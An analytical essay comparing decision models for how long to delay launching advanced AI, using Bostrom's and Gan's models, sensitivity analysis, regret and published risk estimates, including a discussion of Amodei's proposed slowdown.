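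In other models, a single input can cause most of the spread. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) analysed a model of the strength of materials with ten inputs. One input alone explained about 70% of the variance, and the largest interaction explained 6%.

A complete grid is practical here because the formula has only three inputs. A grid of ten inputs at three values each would need 59,049 runs, so larger models rely on random sampling. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, Sobol' (1990) proposed a sampling method for estimating the effect of any group of inputs. He later called this algorithm the main breakthrough and the shares themselves a more or less obvious idea.

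### Who gets credit for an interaction

Interactions account for 41% of the variance, so an input's share depends on how we divide them among the inputs. An input's total share is its main effect plus every interaction that involves it. Francom and Nachtsheim describe it as the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew all the other inputs. Total shares add up to more than 100% because each interaction is counted once for every input it involves.

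Shapley values avoid the double counting. They come from game theory, where they are used to divide a team's winnings among its players. For independent inputs, Shapley values split each interaction equally among the inputs involved, so the shares again add up to 100%.

| Input | Main effect | Total share | Shapley share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ | 31% | 70% | 50% |
| δ | 20% | 51% | 35% |
| p0 | 8% | 23% | 15% |

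All three columns (calculated) rank the inputs in the same order, so for this grid the choice between them affects only the distances.

The total share also indicates whether we could ignore the uncertainty in an input. Sobol′ proved that fixing an input at any single value produces an error, as a fraction of the variance, at least as large as the input's total share. Setting the initial risk, p0, to 20% in all 27 runs produces an error of 23% (calculated), almost exactly that minimum. The initial risk therefore matters too much to ignore, even though it ranks last in every column.

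### One run supplies half of the variance

The shares depend heavily on a few extreme delays, because variance squares each delay's distance from the mean. The 439-year delay alone contributes 51% of the variance, and together with the 301-year delay it contributes 71% (calculated). The finding that γ comes first therefore largely reflects two combinations in which the hazard is very low and safety work is very slow.

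For the same reason, the 31% reduction from learning γ is only an average. The standard deviation of the remaining delays would fall from 103 years to 21 if γ turned out to be 10%, and to about two if it turned out to be 100%. But it would rise to 146 years (calculated) if γ turned out to be 1%, so good evidence that safety research is slow would leave us less sure how long to wait.

Kozlova and Yeomans describe methods that compare whole distributions of results instead of variances. These methods suit lopsided results better, but they use a measure of statistical distance that is harder to interpret. For 27 runs, one can also just read the table.

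### How the ranges decide the ranking

The grid gives γ and δ the same hundredfold range, but their real ranges need not match. Suppose someone is confident that safety progress, γ, lies between 5% and 20% a year. With γ at 5%, 10% and 20%, and everything else unchanged, the hazard, δ, accounts for 47% of the variance, γ for 20%, p0 for 17% and the interactions for 16% (calculated).

Without the enormous delays at 1% progress, the variance due to the hazard δ alone falls from 2,140 square years to 398. Its share rises only because the total variance falls proportionally more, from 10,609 to 846. A share measures how the remaining uncertainty divides among the inputs, so an input with a large share may not be worth much research if the total uncertainty is small.

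Saltelli and colleagues cite the econometrician Edward Leamer's suspicion that modellers who get an inconveniently wide range of results "massage" the uncertainty of their inputs until the results look better. They want reviewers of policy models to check whether anyone has inflated or deflated that uncertainty. Widening an input's range can be as misleading as narrowing it. Bostrom included initial risks from 1% to 99% in his tables to show the full range of possibilities, though he calls some of these values "perhaps unrealistically extreme". Calculating variance shares from such a table, with equal weight for every cell, would mean treating the extremes and the middle values as equally likely.

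Using published values is one way to limit this freedom. For the survival objective, the hazards from the tournament's superforecasters, its experts and Ord are 0.008%, 0.040% and 0.077%. The converted estimates of the rate of safety progress, γ, are 16%, 35% and 63%, and the initial risks are 4%, 30% and 75%. The 27 combinations of these values give delays between 5.5 and 46 years. The rate of safety progress accounts for 64% of the variance, the initial risk for 17% and the hazard for 10% (calculated).

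Replacing the experts' 0.040% with Bostrom's 2.5% reverses the order, with the hazard accounting for 45% of the variance and the rate of progress for 28% (calculated). Much of that 45% comes from the choice of which loss to count, and research on hazards could not settle that choice. For people who agree to count only extinction or a comparable disaster, γ is the input to study, judging by the published numbers.

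That conclusion rests on only a few opinions. Two of the three values of γ and one of the initial risks come from the AI Futures Project. The 1% assumed for the pause sceptic is excluded because it is a guess. Substituting it for the 16% would multiply the standard deviation by about twelve, but γ would still account for the largest share of the variance, 55% (calculated).

The grids also treat the inputs as independent, combining every initial risk with every rate of progress. But γ and p0 are connected, because under Gan's assumptions the same belief about safety research gives a higher γ when the initial risk is lower. The grids therefore include pairs that nobody believes in. According to Francom and Nachtsheim, the usual variance shares are no longer meaningful when inputs depend on each other, but Shapley values still work. Calculating them requires knowing how likely each combination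 is, which nobody has published for these inputs.

Some decisions depend on only one end of an input's range. Gan considers a regulator who promises to cap both monthly danger and the length of the delay, and who must keep both promises at every level of research productivity that can't be ruled out. In the calibrated scenario, this is impossible if productivity is below 0.57 times the fitted value. Ruling out very low productivity could therefore make the guarantee possible, while learning that research might be twice as productive as expected would not help. A variance share counts uncertainty at both ends of the range, so it doesn't separate the two discoveries.

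### Years, or reductions in risk

The ranking changes again if we ask how far the risk should fall before launch instead of how long that takes. We measure how far it should fall by n, the number of reductions, which is zero when the model's result is to launch now. The next table compares this analysis with the others. Its values are calculated, and some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

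| Inputs and result | δ | γ | p0 | Interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide ranges, years | 20% | 31% | 8% | 41% |
| γ only from 5% to 20%, years | 47% | 20% | 17% | 16% |
| Published values, survival hazards only, years | 10% | 64% | 17% | 8% |
| Published values with Bostrom's death rate, years | 45% | 28% | 11% | 16% |
| Wide ranges, reductions in risk | 41% | 41% | 15% | 3% |

The first and last rows use the same 27 combinations. In the last row, δ and γ tie because the required reduction depends only on their ratio and both have a hundredfold range. The interactions almost disappear because the logarithm turns the formula's multiplications into additions and the final division by γ is gone.

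Even the direction of an effect can depend on the unit. Raising γ from 1% to 100% shortens the average delay from 138 years to 5.3 years but increases the average number of reductions from 1.4 to 5.3 (calculated).

Which ranking is useful depends on the decision. A government that has to name a launch date needs the ranking in years, and should worry most about whether safety research is slow. For assessors who only have to set the stopping risk, equal percentage errors in the hazard and the rate of progress matter equally.

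## Changing the form of the model

The formula behind the five input sets and the grids assumes a constant background hazard and safety work that cuts the risk by the same proportion every year, with no lower limit. Variance shares don't measure the effect of these assumptions, because the assumptions aren't numbers. We can test them by keeping the inputs fixed and changing one assumption at a time. Some changes usually move the best delay by only a few years. Changing what happens to research after its early successes, or whether the background hazard is about to change, can move it by decades, as much as most disagreements about the inputs do.

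### Fast progress first, slow progress later

Bostrom doubts that safety work keeps a steady pace. In his multiphase model, Phase 1 lasts until someone has a system ready to launch. Until then, researchers can only study weaker precursors and develop theory, so progress is moderate. In Phase 2, researchers can run the system in a confined setting, look for the ways it fails and use it to speed up their own work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to run out as researchers solve the easiest problems.

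He divides Phase 2 into four parts. In all eight of his scenarios, research cuts the risk at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years (phase 2a) and at 25% a year for the next year (2b). Five years at 5% or 10% follow (2c), and then 2% a year for ever (2d). Phase 1 lasts 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, with progress of 5% or 10% a year. The risk at launch is

p(t) = p0·e^(−R(t))

where R(t) is the sum, over all phases, of the continuous rate multiplied by the years spent in that phase. He keeps the 3% discount rate, the doubled quality of later life and the diminishing returns from his single-rate tables.

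The table gives the best pause in four of the scenarios. The initial risk is the risk today, but the pause starts only when Phase 2 begins.

| Phase 1 | Rate in 2c | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| None | 10% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
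| 5 years at 10% | 10% | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 20 years at 10% | 10% | No pause | No pause | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

The pauses in the last row are short because 20 years of work cut the risk from 50% to 6% (calculated) before the system exists.

In the full table for all eight scenarios, 32 of the 44 pauses longer than zero last exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, which is when phases 2a, 2b and 2c end. The stopping risk depends on the current speed of research, so it jumps when research suddenly slows, while the actual risk stays the same. Everyone whose risk lies between the old and new stopping risks therefore stops at that moment.

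### The same phases with a lower hazard

These pauses are short, which may be due to the form of Bostrom's model, its high death rate, or both. To separate the two causes, we can run his first scenario under the survival objective, with an initial risk of 50% and three hazards. Waiting helps as long as the current phase's continuous rate exceeds δ(1 − p)/p, so each phase has its own stopping risk (calculated).

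| Phase | Risk when it ends | Stopping risk, δ = 2.5% | Stopping risk, δ = 1% | Stopping risk, δ = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2a, 70% a year | 34.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 2b, 25% a year | 26.1% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 0.35% |
| 2c, 5% a year | 20.2% | 32.8% | 16.3% | 1.9% |
| 2d, 2% a year | No end | 55.3% | 33.1% | 4.7% |

At a hazard of 2.5%, the risk is 26.1% when phase 2b ends. The stopping risk jumps from 8.0% to 32.8% at that point, so the pause ends after 1.3 years. Any initial risk between about 15% and 63% would give the same result.

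At a hazard of 1%, phase 2c is worth waiting through but phase 2d is not, so the pause lasts 6.3 years. At 0.1%, even progress of 2% a year is worth waiting for until the risk falls to 4.7%, which takes about 78 years. Waiting that long gives an 88.1% chance of success, compared with 79.3% for launching after 6.3 years (calculated).

Front-loaded progress therefore makes pauses short only if the hazard is high enough that the slow work that follows isn't worth waiting for.

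With a hazard of 2.5%, the survival objective gives the same pause as Bostrom's table for six of his seven initial risks in this scenario. For the seventh, an initial risk of 80%, it gives 6.0 years instead of 6.3 (calculated). His discounting, quality weights and diminishing returns together therefore make almost no difference here. The choice of which loss to count, which sets the hazard, changes the pause by more than 70 years.

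The 78-year result also depends on research continuing to cut the risk by 2% a year for seven decades. If progress in phase 2d were 0.3% a year, the best pause at the 0.1% hazard would again be 6.3 years, and if progress were 1% a year, it would be 86 years (calculated). Bostrom had little reason to examine this rate, since no pause in his main table exceeds 6.3 years and a lower rate would leave that table unchanged. But the rate is one of the most important numbers in the model for someone concerned with extinction.

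### Whether to hurry to the fast phases

Research goes fastest just after the system exists, so building the system sooner might help. Bostrom tests this by letting the planner shorten Phase 1 as well as choose the pause, and sums up the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a 50% initial risk and a Phase 1 of 20 years at 10% a year, the best launch date is 4.1 years from now, which is 15.9 years before Phase 1 would normally end. The planner cuts at least 17 years from Phase 1.

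Under the survival objective with a hazard of 0.1%, the same scenario leads to the opposite conclusion about Phase 1. The planner keeps all 20 years, pauses for another 6.3 and launches after 26.3 years (calculated). Waiting loses so little at this hazard that progress of 10% a year easily justifies it in either phase. The change of hazard therefore removes the case for hurrying to build the system but not the case for pausing once it exists.

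Even at Bostrom's death rate, the case for hurrying is weaker than it appears in the model. The only downside of shortening Phase 1 in the model is losing the safety work that would have happened in those years. Haste could also make the system itself more dangerous, which would raise the initial risk, but the model doesn't include this effect.

### A risk that research cannot remove

In the basic model and the multiphase model alike, enough research can bring the risk as close to zero as anyone likes. Some of the risk may be beyond its reach, for example because certain flaws show up only after launch. Let f be this floor. Only the part of the risk above it shrinks:

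p(t) = f + (p0 − f)·e^(−γt)

Waiting then pays as long as γ(p − f) > δ(1 − p), and the best delay is

t* = (1/γ)·ln[(p0 − f)(δ + γ)/(δ(1 − f))]

With a hazard of 0.1%, progress of 10% a year and an initial risk of 20%, the delay without a floor is 30.1 years. A floor of 5% shortens it to 27.7 years. The table also gives calculated delays for higher floors and a higher hazard.

| Floor | Delay, δ = 0.1% | Risk at launch, δ = 0.1% | Delay, δ = 1% |
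| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.1 years | 1.0% | 7.9 years |
| 5% | 27.7 years | 5.9% | 5.5 years |
| 10% | 24.2 years | 10.9% | 2.0 years |
| 15% | 17.8 years | 15.8% | 0 |

At the lower hazard, even a floor of half the initial risk shortens the delay by only six years. The removable part still has to fall to just under one percentage point, and because the delay depends on the logarithm of the removable risk at the start, starting from 10 points instead of 20 makes little difference. At the higher hazard, waiting is only moderately worthwhile even without a floor, so a floor of 12% is enough to make immediate launch the best choice.

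The floor affects the chance of success more than the best launch date. At a hazard of 0.1%, a 5% floor lowers the chance of success from 96.1% to 91.5% (calculated) but moves the best launch date only about two years earlier.

### Research that cuts hazard instead of probability

In Gan's models, safety research shrinks the cumulative hazard, H, instead of the probability, 1 − e^(−H). If H falls from H0 at the rate γ, the chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is

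W(t) = e^(−(δt + H0·e^(−γt)))

The two dangers now simply add up in the exponent. The best date is the one that makes their sum smallest, which happens when γH = δ:

t* = (1/γ)·ln(γH0/δ)

The next table compares the two forms at an initial risk of 75%, or an H0 of 1.386 (calculated).

| Background hazard | Progress rate | Delay if research cuts probability | Delay if research cuts hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
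| 0.1% | 1% | 211 years | 263 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 43 years | 49 years |
| 0.1% | 63% | 9.8 years | 10.7 years |
| 2.5% | 1% | 4.9 years | 0 |
| 2.5% | 10% | 13 years | 17 years |
| 2.5% | 63% | 4.7 years | 5.6 years |

In most rows the hazard form gives the longer delay. Both quantities have to fall to about the same low level, but the hazard starts at 1.386 and the probability at 0.75. The hazard therefore needs almost one extra halving. This halving takes about a year when research is fast and decades when it is slow.

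The fourth row goes the other way, because a small cut in hazard barely changes a high probability. At first, a year's progress of 1% lowers the risk by 0.75 percentage points in the probability form but by only 0.35 in the hazard form. The loss from waiting that year is equivalent to 0.62 points, so waiting is worthwhile in the probability form but not in the hazard form.

At lower initial risks, the choice of form hardly matters. With a 20% risk, a 0.1% hazard and 10% progress, changing the form lengthens the delay from 30.1 years to 31.1 (calculated). Authors who put the risk at a few percent can therefore use either form, but those who put it at 75% should say which one they mean, especially if they think research is slow.

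### When the background hazard is about to change

So far the hazard has stayed constant. Suppose instead that it is 1% a year now and will fall to 0.1% on a known date, perhaps because a treaty takes effect or a vaccine factory opens. Progress is 10% a year and the initial risk is 20%.

Two launch dates are then worth considering: 7.9 years from now, when the risk reaches the stopping risk for a hazard of 1%, and 30 years from now, when it reaches the stopping risk for 0.1%. The early launch has an 84.0% probability of success. The late launch has an 87.8% probability if the hazard falls in ten years, but only 80.3% if it falls in 20, because humanity then spends ten more years at the higher hazard. The two launches are equally likely to succeed if the hazard falls in 14.9 years (calculated).

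The best delay therefore jumps from about 8 years to 30 when the fall is less than 15 years away, and is never in between. The instant-by-instant test doesn't show this jump, because it gives 7.9 years whenever the fall is more than 7.9 years away.

A rise in the hazard produces no such jump. If the hazard is 0.1% now and will rise to 1% between 7.9 and 30 years from now, the best launch is just before the rise (calculated). If the rise comes earlier, the best delay is 7.9 years, and if it comes later, the best delay is the full 30. A small error in forecasting the rise therefore causes only a small error in the launch date.

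Bostrom considers whether the death rate might rise or fall around the time a launchable system appears. AI just short of that level might spread the ability to make bioweapons, enable swarms of autonomous drones, disrupt politics or raise the stakes enough to start a major war. It might also produce medical breakthroughs, but new treatments need clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. He concludes that a sudden change in mortality would more likely be an increase, which favors short pauses.

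He also points out that a fall in mortality can matter before it happens. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, launching in 50 years might make sense, since most of them could expect to still be alive then. Their risk of death over those 50 years would be about the same as over 9.5 years now, counting five years at the full rate and 45 at a tenth of it (calculated).

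Bostrom's own runs change the death rate at the start of Phase 2. The table gives the pauses for his first scenario.

| Initial risk | Death rate stays at 2.5% | Falls to 0.07% | Falls to 0.07%, with a 1.5% discount rate | Doubles to 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
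| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years | 5.0 years |

In the second column of pauses, the death rate falls by a factor of 35, yet the pause at 50% risk grows only from 1.3 years to 6.3. He says this is because most of the safety gains come early and because the 3% discount rate matters more than the death rate once people rarely die. Delay reduces the value of a success at a yearly rate equal to the sum of the two, which falls only from 5.5% to 3.1% (calculated).

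With a discount rate of 1.5%, the pause at 50% risk grows to 14.9 years. The lower discount rate does not explain the increase by itself, because at the old death rate and without diminishing returns, the pause would still be 1.3 years (calculated).

The discount rate also explains why the result differs from the survival objective if people stop dying altogether. Bostrom says that launching without an extremely long delay could still be best in that case, given a better life afterward, some impatience and continuing safety progress. Under the survival objective, the best delay has no end, because with a hazard of zero, waiting improves the odds of survival as long as research removes any risk at all.

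### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

All these models look for the best launch date. A regulator may instead have to promise that the danger will never exceed some level and that development will not fall too far behind. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when both promises can be kept if nobody knows how productive safety research is.

The model covers the 18-month takeoff from the AI Futures Project's example. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger from the current AI model and all later ones by the same proportion.

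The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month for each. The limit on delay is 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader halted. This limit applies to every milestone, since a rival could overtake the leader at any of them. Full development may therefore take up to 30 months.

The 12 months are not an optimum. For a similar starting point, with a 75% risk and progress of 63% a year, the basic model gave a delay of ten years, but that model did not include a rival.

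The ceiling requires at least 17.2 months of safety research with all of a company's computing power. That fits into the 30 months as long as research is at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan's scenario assumes.

A value above 0.57 doesn't guarantee success, because a company that spends everything on safety never builds the stronger models. Gan constructs a policy that funds safety research and still builds them. For the first 12 months, all computing power goes to safety research. The company then repeats the development path it would have followed at full speed, one year late. Its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so development work that would have taken half of it now takes an eighth, and the rest goes to safety.

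This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unclear whether it does. At 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

Gan does not assign probabilities to different productivities, because a guarantee depends only on the lowest one that the regulator cannot rule out. If productivity could be arbitrarily close to zero, the regulator could not guarantee any ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard. Evidence that raises the lower bound reduces the service customers must lose for the regulator to keep its promises. If the regulator can rule out anything below the assumed value, the policy it needs takes only 4.1% of five years' service from customers, though it leaves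 an 8% risk.

The assumed productivity is a weak point. Gan chose the ceiling so that, at that productivity, a company that slows down just enough to obey it uses exactly the permitted 12 months. The two promises are therefore compatible at that productivity by construction, and the informative result is how little room remains below it.

The gap between the productivity that Gan's policy needs and the minimum for any policy also depends on the form of the model. Gan's policy needs 1.21 times the minimum if knowledge gained from early models fully protects later ones, and 2.2 times the minimum if half of that knowledge is lost.

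The same assumption affects when to pause. Bostrom expects safety research to achieve the most once the final system exists, and Gan tests this idea with a 12-month pause in which the computing power for building stronger models goes to safety instead. With lasting knowledge and constant productivity, the best time to pause is at the start, and doing so lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. Tripling the productivity of research on the final models does not change the best time, and losing half of the early knowledge moves it only to month 2.1. With both changes, the best time moves to month 9.2, and pausing then lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Even in that case, choosing the right month matters much less than pausing at all.

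In that last case, a ceiling can also conflict with lowering the total risk. At a ceiling of 0.15 a month, about three times the original, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 comply. The lowest total risk among these is about 32%, five percentage points more than with the pause at month 9.2, which breaks the ceiling later. A monthly ceiling limits the risk in any one month, but risk can still add up over many months. Thirty months spent exactly at the original ceiling would carry a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than full-speed development with no ceiling.

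## What a wrong delay costs, and how to choose when the inputs are uncertain

Recommended delays can differ widely even when little is at stake. For the pause sceptic, switching between published hazards moved the best delay from zero to 162 years. But with an initial risk of 4%, a launch today succeeds 96% of the time, so no plan could add more than four percentage points to the chance of success. At the superforecasters' hazard, waiting 162 years adds only 1.9 points (calculated).

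Variance shares measure spread in years, so we can't use them to judge how harmful a mistake is. For that, we return to W, the probability that humanity survives both the wait and the launch.

### How much the exact date matters

The table gives W for a hazard of 0.1%, safety progress of 10% a year and an initial risk of 20% (calculated).

| Years waited | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
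| Probability of success | 80.0% | 91.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 95.0% | 90.5% |

The best delay is 30.1 years, but any delay between about 19 and 49 years comes within one percentage point of it. At the best date, the gain from waiting a little longer exactly equals the loss, so a small error in either direction costs almost nothing. For an error of Δt years, the proportional loss is roughly

½·δ(δ + γ)·(Δt)²

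Doubling the error therefore roughly quadruples the loss. This approximation fails for large errors, where the direction also matters. In this example, launching 30 years too early loses 16 points, compared with about two for launching 30 years too late (calculated). This is because the transition risk falls fastest at the start of the delay, while each extra year at the end reduces the result by only about a tenth of a point.

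The formula also shows that timing needs more care when the hazard and progress rates are high. Both are low here, so launching five years late loses 0.1 points. With the inputs for people alive now, a 2.5% hazard and 35% progress, the same error loses 5.5 points (calculated).

### Planning for the wrong hazard

People miss the best date mainly because they have the inputs wrong. The resulting loss, called regret, is the difference between the result of the chosen delay and the best result available under the true inputs. In the next table, progress stays at 10% and the initial risk at 20%, while the hazard is either 0.1% or 1% (calculated).

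| Delay chosen | Success if δ = 0.1% | Regret | Success if δ = 1% | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.9 years | 90.2% | 5.9 points | 84.0% | 0 |
| 15 years | 94.1% | 2.0 points | 82.2% | 1.8 points |
| 30.1 years | 96.1% | 0 | 73.3% | 10.7 points |

Waiting too long is now the worse mistake, because a planner who underestimates the hazard spends 22 extra years exposed to ten times the danger they expected. A delay of about 15 years keeps the regret to two points or less in both cases, and a planner can choose it without assigning a probability to either hazard. If the two hazards are equally likely, a 14-year delay gives the highest average chance of success.

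Regret works for questions of fact, such as how often pandemics occur, but not for the choice between counting extinctions and counting individual deaths, because no discovery can settle that choice. Someone who cares about both can still ask how much a plan worsens one outcome to improve the other.

A reader commenting on Bostrom's paper used his life-years model to find the latest launch date possible if people alive now gave up 10% of their best possible life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk at launch drops from 18.6% to 6.3% (calculated from the initial risk and its yearly decline). Giving up half of life expectancy delays every launch in Bostrom's grid by at least 28 years.

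So in that cell a fairly small concession to future generations removes two-thirds of the launch risk. The reader's 10% is arbitrary, and the exchange is pointless where safety research makes no progress, as the reader acknowledged. But the example shows that a person who gives most weight to the living need not accept risks nearly as high as those Bostrom's pure version recommends.

### Why averaging the delays goes wrong

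Suppose that safety progress is equally likely to be 1% or 100% a year, with a hazard of 0.1% and an initial risk of 20%. The best delay is 79 years in the slow case and 5.3 years in the fast one. The best single delay is about 10 years, well below the 42-year average of the two (calculated).

| Delay | Success if γ = 1% | Success if γ = 100% | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.3 years | 80.6% | 99.4% | 89.99% |
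| 10 years | 81.1% | 99.0% | 90.05% |
| 42 years | 83.3% | 95.9% | 89.59% |
| 79 years | 84.0% | 92.4% | 88.22% |

After ten years, fast research has removed practically all of the risk, so a further year helps only if research is slow. In that case it removes about 0.18 percentage points of risk. The slow case has a probability of one half, so the expected gain is 0.09 points. The extra year of hazard brings an average loss of about 0.09 points, whether research is fast or slow. The gain in the slow case therefore has to outweigh the loss from waiting in both cases, which it does for only ten years.

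Averaging the delays here lowers the chance of success by less than half a percentage point, but it does more harm when a few inputs produce very long delays. The 27 combinations in the wide grid gave an average delay of 58 years. If all 27 are equally likely, waiting 58 years succeeds 77.8% of the time, while the best single delay, about 18 years, succeeds 82.9% of the time (calculated). The few very long delays pull the average up, but in the cases where the hazard is 1% a year, a 58-year wait carries a 44% chance of extinction before launch.

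A planner should average the chances of success at each date, then choose the date with the highest average. Advisers who report only their preferred delays don't give the planner enough information to do this, because the planner also needs to know how much worse each adviser thinks the other dates would be.

### The next year

Nobody has to choose a total delay today if the decision can be made again later. In the basic model, waiting a little longer pays now if

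δ < γ·p0/(1 − p0)

The limit is 2.5% a year for progress of 10% a year and an initial risk of 20%. It is slightly lower for a full year's wait, at 2.4%, because the risk falls during the year and leaves less to gain from waiting longer (calculated). Even Ord's hazard of 0.077% is far below either limit, so someone who has these inputs and counts only existential catastrophes should wait the year, whichever published hazard is right.

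In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a slowdown of about this length. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan would let training continue, but would put outside evaluators inside AI companies, have companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then seek worldwide coordination.

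Amodei's statement contains no numbers, so we can't check it directly with the basic model, but we can use the model to work out who should want the extra time. For each of the five input sets, the table gives the calculated gain in the chance of success from waiting one or two years instead of launching at once. For people alive now, success means that a given person survives both the wait and the launch.

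| Set | Best total delay | Gain from one year | Gain from two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause sceptic | 3.9 years | 0.001 points | 0.002 points |
| Two-year pause | 14 years | 8.8 points | 15 points |
| Safety-case regime | 10 years | 35 points | 54 points |
| Plan A | 32 years | 11 points | 20 points |
| People alive now | 4.3 years | 6.9 points | 11 points |

Four of the input sets strongly favour both years, although their total delays range from 4.3 to 32 years. The sceptic's gain is too small to matter.

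This agreement arises partly because most of these rates of progress come from people who were estimating how much good a year or two would do. It also would not hold for a reader who thinks the initial risk is low and counts individual deaths. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year and an initial risk of 5%, waiting is worthwhile only if safety progress exceeds 48% a year. Halving the risk in two years, a reasonable reading of "greatly reduce", requires progress of only 35% a year. At the actual death rate of 0.8% a year, the threshold falls to 15% (calculated).

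Amodei takes the deaths during a delay seriously. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His case for slowing down therefore depends on the risk being substantial and safety progress being fast. If either condition fails, the people who would die during the extra year could legitimately object to the delay.

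### When the total matters now

Agreement about the next year leaves open some of what has to happen in it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project called Amodei's follow-up essay a step in the right direction, but argued in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

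The United States has nowhere near that long a lead over China, so Lifland thinks such a delay probably needs an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. So even if two people would both wait this year, the one who expects to need 20 years has a reason to start talks immediately that the one who expects to need one year does not.

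The one-year test also assumes that waiting now leaves later choices unchanged. If a rival limits the total delay to about a year, as in Gan's model, using that year now leaves none for later. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. An early pause might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would do more good. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving, so AI advances abruptly once the pause ends.

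A commenter on the web version replied that several of these describe a failed pause, because a successful one would also stop progress in hardware and algorithms and last until there was a consensus on safety. That is a fair point about the ideal policy, but a government deciding whether to attempt a pause has to consider the chance that it will fail in one of these ways.

People can also change some of the inputs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully people train, inspect and restrain their models, so building it is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. In the basic model, speeding up safety research can improve the chance of success more than getting the launch date exactly right. In the example with a 0.1% hazard, launching ten years too early lowers that chance by 0.7 percentage points, and launching ten years too late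 lowers it by 0.4. Doubling the rate of safety progress raises the best possible chance by 1.6 points, from 96.1% to 97.7% (calculated).

### A rule instead of a date

Waiting can also reveal which inputs are correct. For the planner who doesn't know whether safety progress is 1% or 100% a year, the risk after 5.3 years is either 19% or 0.1%. If she can tell which it is at that point, she can launch if progress is fast and keep waiting until year 79 if it is slow. This raises the overall chance of success from 90.0% to 91.7% (calculated), which no fixed launch date can match.

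Telling them apart is the difficult part, and Bostrom builds a model in which people can do so only imperfectly. He separates making a system safer from finding out how safe it is, two benefits of safety work that his other models combine. The model starts when a system is ready to launch. The system's risk at that moment is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the planner considers all seven equally likely. The risk then falls on the same schedule as in his multiphase model, fast at first and slowly later.

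The planner tests the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with risk r fails the test with probability r. By the first test, the planner's average estimate of the risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass then lowers it to 24% and a failure raises it to 64% (calculated). Bostrom points out that the tests are better at identifying terrible systems than at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

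After each result, the planner updates the probabilities of the seven starting risks by Bayes' rule and decides whether to launch or continue. Bostrom finds the best policy by computer, working backwards from the last possible date. The policy specifies what to do after each possible series of results.

When the system is ready today and the later phases bring progress of 5% and then 2% a year, the best fixed pause without tests is 3.9 years. With tests, the expected pause is 1.4 years if the true starting risk is 1%, 4.9 years if it is 50% and 8.9 years if it is 99%. A planner who knew that the risk was 1% would launch immediately, so the 1.4-year pause is due to uncertainty about the risk. Comparing these pauses directly with those in the multiphase table would confuse the effect of testing with the effect of this uncertainty.

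Bostrom measures the effect of testing by giving both planners the same initial ignorance. The table shows four of his eight scenarios.

| Work before the system exists | Later progress (phase 2c) | Average pause, without and with tests | Average launch risk, without and with tests | Gain in expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% a year | 3.90 and 5.05 years | 22.9% and 20.6% | 3.58% |
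| None | 10% a year | 6.30 and 4.23 years | 15.4% and 16.9% | 2.95% |
| 5 years at 10% | 10% a year | 1.50 and 3.03 years | 15.1% and 11.5% | 1.71% |
| 20 years at 10% | 10% a year | 0.30 and 0.25 years | 4.2% and 4.2% | 0.06% |

In the second row, testing makes the average launch riskier but leaves the planner better off, because passing systems launch sooner and the years saved are worth more under Bostrom's objective than the added 1.5 points of risk. A regulator who judged testing programmes only by the risk at launch would consider this one a failure, and someone who counts future generations might well agree.

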